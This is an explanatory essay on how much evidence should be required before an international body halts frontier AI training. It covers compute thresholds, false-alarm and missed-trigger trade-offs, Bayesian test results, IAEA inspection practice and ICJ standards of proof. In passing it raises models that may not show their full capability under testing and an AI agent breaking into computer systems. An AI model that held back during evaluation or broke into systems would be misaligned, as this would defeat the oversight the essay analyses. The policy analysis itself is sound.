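# Standards of Evidence for Triggering an International Halt on AI Training

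## What a training trigger is and what a finding involves

A conditional halt on AI training is an agreement to stop specified kinds of training only once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Training is the stage at which a developer adjusts a model's billions of numerical parameters by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, and most of a model's abilities come from it. Proposals for an international halt concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. If the trigger is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, somebody has to decide whether a particular model has it, usually on incomplete evidence. A finding is the formal conclusion that the trigger has or has not been met.

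### From observation to halt

An invented treaty clause might require the parties to stop all training of frontier models when any model can carry out AI research without human help. No treaty contains this clause, but real drafters worry about the capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The paper's reason for halting at that point is a feedback loop in which AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could build better AI systems, which would do the work better still. Within months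 or a few years, the result could be far beyond human ability.

Suppose an engineer leaves a model running over a weekend and finds on Monday that it has devised a change to a training method, run the experiments and produced a result that holds up. By itself this is only an observation. The engineer may have chosen the problem, restarted the experiments when they crashed, or forgotten nine earlier weekends when the model failed. Evidence is the material that lets other people check the claim: logs of every attempt, including failures, a record of each human intervention, the tools and computing time the model had, and ideally a repeat by outsiders on fresh research problems. A body named in the treaty, such as a council of member states, then compares the evidence with the wording of the treaty's trigger clause and makes its finding. If it finds that the trigger has occurred, governments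 order developers to stop the training runs the clause covers, and inspectors check that the chips are idle or doing permitted work.

This process can fail early, if the developer doesn't report what it observed, or late, if a government ignores the finding. The wording of the clause is also ambiguous. "Can" might mean succeeding once in ten attempts or nine times in ten, and a person who only picks the research topic is arguably helping. Drafters can settle some of this in advance by naming tasks and success rates, but the more exact they are, the less closely the test may match the danger they had in mind.

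Even a well-drafted clause will leave some cases in doubt, and the council needs rules for deciding them. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the council makes a finding. Suppose the members, after reading all the evidence, put the chance that the model meets the clause at 70%. They would find that the trigger has occurred if the standard is "more likely than not", but could not if it is 90% confidence. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and the party that bears it loses the point if the evidence falls short. This burden may rest on the state that wants the halt or on the developer that wants to keep training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the treaty advocates Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put it on developers.

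How much the burden of proof matters depends on the standard. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability and *s* the standard. If the state that wants the halt carries the burden, training stops only when *p* is at least *s*. If the developer carries it, the developer must show with confidence *s* that the capability is absent, so training stops whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *s*. At a standard of 90%, the outcome therefore depends on who carries the burden whenever *p* is above 10% and below 90%. At a standard of 50%, it depends on the burden only when *p* is exactly 50%.

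### The questions inside a finding

To decide whether the trigger has occurred, a council may have to answer several questions, and evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

One question in a finding is whether the model has the capability at all, which a good test score does not establish. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The same applies to the research clause, since a model might solve every set exercise in machine learning and still be unable to choose a worthwhile problem or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Righetti's inference from failure to safety also depends on the testers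 having got the model to do its best.

The council may also have to consider whether safeguards offset the capability. Safeguards are measures a developer puts around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, restricting who may use it, monitoring its use and protecting its parameters from theft. Whether they matter depends on the treaty's wording. The invented clause mentions only what a model can do, so even a perfectly safeguarded model would trigger it. A clause about unacceptable risk would require the council to weigh the safeguards too. The usual ones are poorly suited to limiting a model's use for AI research, because refusals and customer restrictions keep outsiders from using the model, while the people most likely to use it for AI research are the developer's own staff. A relevant safeguard would have to limit internal use, and inspectors would have to keep checking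 that it did.

The evidence must also concern the right model. Developers keep many versions of a model, including snapshots from different points in training, versions with and without safety training, and versions with more tools or more computing time per task. Results from a snapshot taken in April are weak evidence about a version that has had six more months of training. A halt also applies to training runs, some of which may have no connection with the model that the testers examined. The invented clause avoids this second problem by stopping all frontier training when any model qualifies. A narrower clause, covering only the successors of the qualifying model, would require proof that a given training run is producing one of those successors.

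### Why computation is easier to police

Most treaty proposals sidestep these questions, at least to begin with, by limiting the computation that goes into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on decimal numbers. An inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips, the rate at which each one works and the time for which they run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the draft, has an example: 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Since 730 days is about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, the figure implies roughly 10^15 operations per second from each chip:

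16 × 10^15 × 6.3 × 10^7 ≈ 10^24

Two inspectors who count the same chips over the same period should arrive at about the same total computation, and a developer can calculate it before the run begins. Once negotiators settle the remaining disputes over counting rules, such as whether to include computation that developers spend on a model after its main training run, inspectors only have to measure the total.

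Nobody can make a comparable calculation for "can carry out AI research without human help". Someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much help disqualifies a result, and infer from the tasks tested how the system would perform on other research. Scholefield and colleagues, writing in March 2025, judged that nobody yet knew how to make such evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. They noted that rewording a prompt can change a score considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had said it could not certify a system as safe. PauseAI, a campaign group, did include capability in its proposed threshold, defined as abilities that developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4, an older model. It conceded that such a rule might be hard to enforce.

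MIRI chose to limit computation partly because capabilities are hard to judge, but also because of timing. Its staff write that they would ideally limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A computation limit applies before there is a model to contain. The research clause, by contrast, takes effect when a model that can do AI research already exists. Stopping further training would leave that model and any stolen copies in place, and whoever held them could use them to develop better algorithms. Testing at intervals during training would help, provided that the ability grew gradually and the testers recognised it.

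The November 2025 draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and the governing body may monitor and pause them. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Developers may keep using models that predate the agreement, but may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. To make the limits verifiable, the parties would track AI chips from the factory onwards and forbid clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these let developers get more capability from the same computation.

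The draft still requires judgement, but from the negotiators who pick the number. MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous capability takes, and calls its own figure a gamble. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start their controls anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The capability that a fixed amount of computation can produce also rises over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent trend is faster. It imagines its agreement taking effect after one or two years. Even at the slower rate, the computation needed would fall ninefold in two years, so a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could match what 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved when MIRI wrote. That is more than was used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or gpt-oss-120B (about 5 ×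 10^24), two near-frontier models of 2025.

MIRI proposes setting the limit well below the frontier and letting the parties revise it. This is a reasonable response to not knowing where the danger lies, but MIRI acknowledges that it forbids many models that would have been harmless and useful. Anyone who later proposes to raise or lower the limit, or to end the halt because developers can now proceed safely, will need evidence about capabilities and some view of how much evidence is enough.

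Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, a model trained with more than a threshold amount of computation must be audited but is not banned. The audits cover the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees them and can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. This would stop fewer harmless models than a ban would, and auditors could start work before a model is finished, which partly addresses MIRI's worry about timing. But a pause requires a finding of unacceptable risk, so auditors must still answer all the questions about capability, safeguards and versions, and must do so while training continues.

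### What exists in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states contained a binding trigger for either capability or computation. The nearest American instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee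 of the company's board receives the reports.

These arrangements could produce observations and some of the evidence a council would want, but they don't provide for findings that bind anyone outside the company. The signatories promise to fix the problems they discover, but not to stop training, and the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

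Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular exchanges on risks and benefits, the next by November, according to the White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An incident channel needs its own small trigger, the point at which one government must notify the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments still had to agree on that threshold, and that each would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be one likely case for notification.

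Chinese commentary before the November talks focused on the same gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview by Yuyuan Tantian, an account with links to China's state broadcaster, gave priority to defining major risks and the kinds of model behaviour that amount to a serious loss of control. It also called for reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report. The American agenda was less specific. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would make it easier for both governments to eventually accept the same evidence, but Bessent's description did not cover training itself, which happens before release.

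Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding concerns the use of AI systems, not their training. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but the account includes no threshold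 or procedure.

Neither summit brought a treaty closer. At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, after the summit, and were preparing it within their existing trade consultations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

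## False alarms and missed triggers

A council can decide how sure it should be before ordering a halt by comparing the two mistakes it could make. In a false alarm, it finds that the trigger has occurred when it has not, and training stops unnecessarily. In a missed trigger, it fails to find that the trigger has occurred, and dangerous training continues. The council could eliminate one of these mistakes by always or never ordering a halt, but any other rule carries some risk of both.

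### The basic rule

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed trigger, in any common unit, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. The council puts the probability that the model has the capability at *p*. If it orders a halt, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it lets training continue, the expected cost is *pM*. Halting is the cheaper choice when

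(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed trigger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, or "more likely than not". The same formula can be used to work out the ratio of harms that a given threshold implies. A council that insists on 95% confidence is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed trigger, because 19/(19 + 1) is 0.95. Hardly anyone who wants a treaty on dangerous AI believes false alarms are that much worse, although a demand for 95% confidence can sound like ordinary caution.

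*M* is an average over everything that might follow a missed trigger, including cases in which nothing happens. If an undetected capability leads to disaster one time in a hundred, and the disaster does 5,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary halt, *M* is 50 times *F*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for AI misuse on expected harm, which is the same kind of average. It would calculate expected harm from an explicit model of how the harm could occur and how the developer releases the system.

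The rule comes from medicine, where doctors may have to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer derived it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives *F*/(*F* + *M*). Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that few doctors use the model, because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones doctors apply in practice. A council of governments might find the rule just as hard to follow if it meant stopping an industry on a 2% probability.

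### When a halt prevents only part of the harm

The basic rule assumes that a justified halt is free and removes all the danger. In reality a halt leaves chips idle and delays useful products even when the capability is real, and countries outside the agreement may keep training. Suppose instead that a halt costs *F* whether or not it was needed, and averts only a share *e* of the harm. The expected cost of halting is then *F* + *p*(1 − *e*)*M*, while the expected cost of carrying on is still *pM*. Halting is cheaper when

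*p* > *F*/(*eM*)

When *M* is 50 times *F* and *e* is 0.4, the threshold is 5%. If the halt averted all the harm, the threshold would be 2%, almost the same as before, so nearly all of the increase comes from the harm that the halt fails to prevent. If *e* were below 0.02, even certainty would not justify halting. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, in which *e* is the proportion of a patient's risk that a treatment removes.

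The value of *e* probably falls as a halt goes on. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to catch up with the signatories and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. Finke therefore recommends letting signatories withdraw at four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead. On these figures, a halt might prevent most of the harm in its first few months but much less over several years, unless the outsiders join, which Finke expects signatories to press them to do.

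### What one test result is worth

To use either rule, the council needs a value for *p*, which it can get by combining a test result with its prior, the probability it assigned before the test. Suppose its prior that a model has the capability is 5%. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of models that have the capability, and a false-positive rate of 10%, meaning that it flags 10% of models that don't.

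Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have the dangerous capability. The test flags 40 of these and 95 of the 950 models without it. By Bayes' rule, a flagged model has about a 30% chance (40 in 135) of having the capability. An unflagged model has about a 1.2% chance (10 in 865), provided that the testers elicited the models' full capabilities.

A 30% probability is well short of "more likely than not", so a council with that standard would let training continue after a positive result. But 30% is far above the basic rule's 2% threshold, and above the 5% threshold for a halt that prevents only part of the harm. The 5% prior is also above 2%, so a council that followed the basic rule would halt training before the test, and the test's only use would be to lift the halt if the result was negative. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* has separate thresholds for testing a patient and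 for treating without a test, since a test is worth doing only when the result could change the decision.

Testers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score for a positive result, but they then miss more models that have the capability. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 2% and the sensitivity to 40%. A positive result then raises the probability that a model has the capability from 5% to 51%, just enough to meet a "more likely than not" standard. A negative result lowers it only to 3.1%, which is too high to lift a halt under the 2% rule. The table applies four policies to the same 1,000 models, treating each model as a separate decision and using the costs of the basic rule.

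| Policy | False alarms | Missed triggers | Total cost if a miss is 50 times as bad (one false alarm = 1) | Total cost if a false alarm is 19 times as bad (one miss = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for every model | 950 | 0 | 950 | 18,050 |
| Halt after a positive on the original test | 95 | 10 | 595 | 1,815 |
| Halt after a positive on the stricter test | 19 | 30 | 1,519 | 391 |
| Never halt | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |

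If a missed trigger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, relying on the stricter test is worse than halting for every model without testing. If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed trigger, the best policy is never to halt, because halting would require 95% confidence and neither test can provide it.

### How false alarms accumulate

A treaty body would test many models over the years. If each test has a 10% false-positive rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 harmless models is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A single false alarm would halt all frontier training under a clause that any one model can trigger. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 18%.

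Missed triggers also accumulate. If three models have the capability and the sensitivity is 80%, the chance of missing at least one is 49%.

### Detection goals in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both false alarms and missed violations for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with peaceful nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. Mathematicians who study arms control model such checks as a game between an inspector and a party that may cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version in which the inspector raises a false alarm with probability α when the other party acts legally, and misses a violation with probability β. IAEA statisticians use the same two quantities.

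The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists 90%, 50% and 20% as common detection goals. It gives 1% as an example of the small false-alarm probability that inspectors generally set. The IAEA's 2001 edition had only the 90% and 20% goals, with a false-alarm probability of 5% or less. In the early 1980s the IAEA described its aim as 90–95% detection with false alarms below 5%.

Inspectors must check more items to reach a higher detection goal. The IAEA glossary gives the number as *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up, where *N* is the number of items in a store, β is the accepted chance of picking no falsified item, and *D* is the number of items a thief would have to tamper with to obtain enough material for a bomb. In a store of 100 containers where a thief would need to tamper with five, inspectors must check 5 containers for a 20% chance of picking a falsified one, 13 for 50% and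 37 for 90%. The IAEA warns that the actual chance of detection can be lower than the goal, because an inspector may measure a falsified container and notice nothing wrong.

An advisory group proposed the numbers for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The goals did not come from a calculation like the one above. The IAEA wrote that they "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and depend partly on policy.

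A nuclear false alarm also has much milder consequences than a halt on AI training. In 1982 the IAEA made almost 1,700 inspections. If each had been a single statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and nobody had been cheating, about 85 would have raised an alarm. The IAEA found many anomalies every year, but its staff investigated them and traced most to causes such as printing errors and imprecise measurements. It said this follow-up made the real rate of false alarms far lower than 5%. In about twenty years of inspections it had never concluded that a country had diverted material, and it had told its governing board only twice that it temporarily could not rule out diversion.

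The 5% and 1% figures therefore limit how often the agency opens an unnecessary inquiry. They are not standards of proof, and using them that way in a treaty would also be a mistake about probability. If one country in a thousand is diverting material, and inspectors have a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that a country is guilty after an alarm is only about 1.8%.

Nuclear inspectors also have a clearer idea of what they are looking for than AI testers, who have no agreed unit of dangerous capability. The inspectors' goals are based on a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and they can weigh and analyse what they find. Even so, the IAEA had to relax its goal to as much as five significant quantities at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, partly because of measurement uncertainty.

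Detection must also come in time to be useful. The IAEA's 2001 goal was to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, although it estimated that a country could turn the metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Cochran found this mismatch puzzling and argued that even a month was too short for the agency to report a diversion and for diplomatic pressure to work. Late discovery lowers *e* because a halt prevents less harm once someone has copied or stolen the dangerous model.

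### Disputes over the inputs

Governments will disagree about how much harm a false alarm or a missed trigger would do. Finke assumes that countries negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth, which makes an unnecessary halt expensive. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This comparison will persuade only people who already believe that a halt would do little harm compared with the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

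However, the parties don't have to agree on an exact ratio. In the example, a positive result justifies a halt for anyone who thinks a missed trigger is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a negative result justifies continuing for anyone who puts the ratio below about 85. Two governments that put the ratio at 5 and 60 should therefore make the same decision after seeing the result. If a halt does *F* worth of damage whether or not the danger is real, and averts 40% of the harm when it is, the range becomes about 8 to 216.

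Rival states are harder to reconcile, because a halt would harm them by different amounts. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a halt would give the United States less chance to use that lead. Suppose an unnecessary halt harms the leading state by 10 units and the trailing state by 1, while a missed trigger harms each by 50. The leader would then favor a halt if the probability that it was needed exceeded 17%, and the follower if it exceeded 2%, so they would disagree about any model between those thresholds. The follower might even welcome a false alarm that let it catch up. The two states could agree on a threshold before anyone knows which model will come up for a decision, and compensate whichever state has to stop. This would help, but the leader can guess that its own models will usually be considered first.

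The prior of 5% is also a judgement. With a prior of 1%, a positive result raises the probability that the model has the capability to 7.5%, and with a prior of 20% it raises it to 67%. Experts can estimate such numbers, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the most needed estimates for biological risks, those of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, are still missing. Testers can at least report the strength of their evidence separately from the prior. On the original test, a model with the capability is eight times as likely to produce a positive result as one without it. This factor doesn't depend on the prior, so each government can apply it to its own.

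A low threshold also makes the choice of prior less important. The positive results just mentioned all give probabilities above 5%, so a council with that threshold would halt in every case. Under a "more likely than not" threshold, the prior would decide whether the council halts, since a positive result raises the probability to 50% only if the prior was above 11%. With the 5% threshold, the prior can still matter after a negative result. If it was 20%, a model that passes the test still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold.

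These probabilities also apply only to capabilities that someone thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests should not be the main trigger for a pause, because they cannot reveal unknown ways a system could fail. It proposes a computation limit instead, adjusted using broad capability tests. A treaty could reasonably include both triggers, so that a negative result for one capability would not permit training runs of unlimited size.

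Several tests can produce much stronger evidence than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. In the example, a second independent positive result would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, and a third would raise it to 96%. If the second test repeats the mistakes of the first, the probability stays at 30% however many times the testers run it. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which do not. If shared errors made all 20 harmless models pass or fail together, the chance of any false alarm would fall from 88% to 10%, but a false alarm would flag all 20.

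The best remedy is to use methods with different weaknesses and to count near-identical tests as one. Nuclear inspectors can estimate their systematic error by measuring samples of known composition. AI testers could similarly estimate their false positive rate by running their tests on older models widely agreed to be harmless. To estimate sensitivity, they would need models already known to have the dangerous capability, and these may not exist for the most serious capabilities.

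### Very large harms and failing agreements

The decision rule can also justify almost anything if someone assumes a large enough harm. If a missed trigger could end in human extinction, a negotiator might put *M* at a million times *F*, which gives a threshold of about one in a million. Starting from a prior of 5%, a council would then need eight independent negative results from the original test before it let training continue. Developers are unlikely to manage that, so the halt would in practice be permanent. Someone who believes the harm is this large should argue for an unconditional halt rather than a trigger, such as MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs, which does not depend on a finding about any model.

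An opponent can argue in the same way that a halt might allow a reckless country outside the agreement to build superintelligence first. If that would be just as catastrophic, *F* is enormous too. Neither side should win just by naming a larger disaster. Each should have to set out the steps from a wrong decision to the harm, with a probability for each step, so that others can challenge them. A low threshold could still be justified, but not simply by assigning a larger value to *M*.

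Repeated false alarms might also destroy the agreement. Finke expects a state to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, especially if the other parties have no technical means of stopping it. False alarms also weaken the reason for restraint. In the original example, a developer faces a 10% chance of a positive result if its models lack the capability and an 80% chance if they have it, so staying below the trigger reduces the risk of a halt by 70 percentage points. With a false-positive rate of 50%, it would reduce the risk by only 30 points.

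The council can include this danger in *F*. If each false alarm had a 10% chance of ending the agreement, and losing the agreement would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary halt, the expected harm from a false alarm would be 11 times as high as before. With *M* still at 50, the threshold would rise from 2% to 18%. Missed triggers could also end the agreement once they came to light. If each had the same 10% chance of doing so, *M* would rise to 60 and the threshold would fall to about 15%. The 30% probability after a positive result in the original example would still justify a halt. The council could lower the threshold further by starting with a less harmful response, such as a short pause while others check the result. Nuclear inspectors similarly investigate an anomaly before anyone accuses a government of cheating.

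## Standards of proof in international courts

Depending on its inputs, the cost comparison can justify a halt at a probability of 2%, 5% or 18%. Instead of calculating a threshold, international judges describe the confidence they need in phrases such as "fully conclusive" or "reasonable grounds to believe", and they usually ask for stronger evidence when the accusation is more serious. Lawyers drafting a trigger clause would probably borrow these phrases, because courts have already applied them to disputes between states. But the phrases come from cases about mines, missiles and massacres, and judges chose them partly for reasons that may not apply to an AI model.

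### Mines and missiles

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for cases between states. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines, colluded with Yugoslavia in laying them, or at least known about them.

In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ (1949) set aside the claim that Albania itself had laid the mines because Britain offered no evidence for it. Britain also alleged that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia, relying on a witness who said he had seen crews loading mines onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The court found this insufficient because a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

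Britain did prove that Albania had known about the mines. The judges held that a state's control over its waters does not prove that it knows everything that happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But Albania's control had kept Britain from collecting direct evidence, so they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest one was 500 metres from the shore. When Britain later swept the channel, Albania protested the sweeping but did not mention the mines.

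According to the editorial comment *Corfu Channel Case*, this kind of evidence would not have been enough to prove complicity, and allowing it in practice shifted the burden of proof. A government trying to show what a rival's secret model can do would face the same difficulty as Britain, since the rival controls both the model and the records.

Evidence can also suggest who was responsible for an attack without being enough to prove it. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and in April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine. The United States blamed Iran, which was then at war with Iraq, and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ (2003) held that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either.

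The American evidence about the missile included satellite pictures that the judges found unclear and a statement a Kuwaiti officer made ten years later. The English text gave the missile's direction, but the Arabic text did not. The United States also cited shipping organisations and journals that had blamed Iran, but the judges did not know their sources and warned that many reports of a fact can come from a single source. The evidence about the mine was better, because searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

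The judges declined to say whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile. The United States bore the burden of proof, so it lost when the evidence did not establish that Iran was responsible. It might have lost even if the judges had thought Iran 60% likely to be responsible. They never explained how much evidence would have been enough, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised them for this in a separate opinion. Developers would have the same complaint about a treaty that let the council set the standard case by case.

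### "Fully conclusive" evidence

Some of the ICJ's strictest language on proof concerns genocide. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing and certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the court required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". Bosnia proved that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, but not that Serbia had committed it.

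Intent is usually the hardest element to prove, since governments seldom write it down. The court will infer it from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference would be reasonable. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it accepted that Serb forces had killed many Croats, but dismissed Croatia's claim because it thought the forces aimed to drive the Croats out rather than destroy them as a group. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes these requirements as designed to make findings of genocide rare.

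On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority in 2017. This was the first time it had held a state responsible for committing genocide, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court still required fully conclusive evidence, and genocidal intent still had to be the only reasonable inference.

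They may have been less strict in practice. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority weighed UN reports, witness statements and satellite images together, and considered earlier discrimination and hate speech. The majority also drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had withheld information or refused access to investigators. The six dissenters replied that the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations.

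The legal scholar Marko Milanovic finds some truth in their criticism. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he writes that the court treated the evidence much more flexibly than in its earlier genocide cases, although he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Fifteen judges had the same evidence and largely the same rules, and still split nine to six. A council of governments with their own interests in the result would hardly do better just because its treaty used a familiar standard of proof.

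Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, complains that people confuse the standard of proof with the rule about inferences and the meaning of intent. A clause that triggers a halt on AI training could cause similar confusion. Council members might disagree about how sure they must be, what a test score allows them to infer, or whether "can carry out AI research" means once or reliably. Changing the standard of proof would settle only the first of these disagreements.

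An "only reasonable inference" rule would also make a trigger very hard to meet. Suppose a model solves nine out of ten research problems. It may have the capability, or it may have seen the answers during training, received help from an engineer or benefited from lenient marking. The council could not find that the model had the capability while any of the other explanations remained reasonable.

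In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) argues that courts should ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent, since an army may want both to expel a population and to destroy it. The council could ask the same questions about memorised answers. If the model had seen three of the problems before but solved the other six without help, memorisation would explain part of its score without showing that it lacked the capability. These questions make the rule more workable, but drafters who want to catch most dangerous models still have little reason to adopt a test that makes findings rare.

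### Less demanding standards

"Clear and convincing" evidence is a standard from American law that lies between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a panel of five arbitrators, applied it to claims from the two countries' war of 1998–2000. The commission wanted strong evidence because some claims were grave, including the abuse of prisoners of war. But it declined to require the criminal standard of proof because it was judging states, not individuals.

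When the commission set the compensation in 2009, it still required clear and convincing evidence that damage had occurred, but accepted weaker proof of the amount, which it regarded as a less politically charged question. The awards, which totaled more than $300 million, therefore depended partly on weaker proof.

UN fact-finding missions generally report what they have "reasonable grounds to believe", which roughly means they have enough reliable information to satisfy a careful and impartial observer. The mission that investigated Myanmar used this standard, and the ICJ later had to decide how far to rely on its conclusions under a stricter one. In a second post for EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic explains that the judges thought the mission's methods were rigorous but treated its findings cautiously because of the lower standard. They gave considerable weight to another UN body that had gathered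 evidence for use in criminal trials.

A treaty could similarly have a technical panel report to the council. If the treaty required conclusive evidence and the panel found only reasonable grounds to believe that a model could do AI research, the council could not simply adopt the panel's conclusion. It would have to examine the test logs and ask how the panel had dealt with other explanations.

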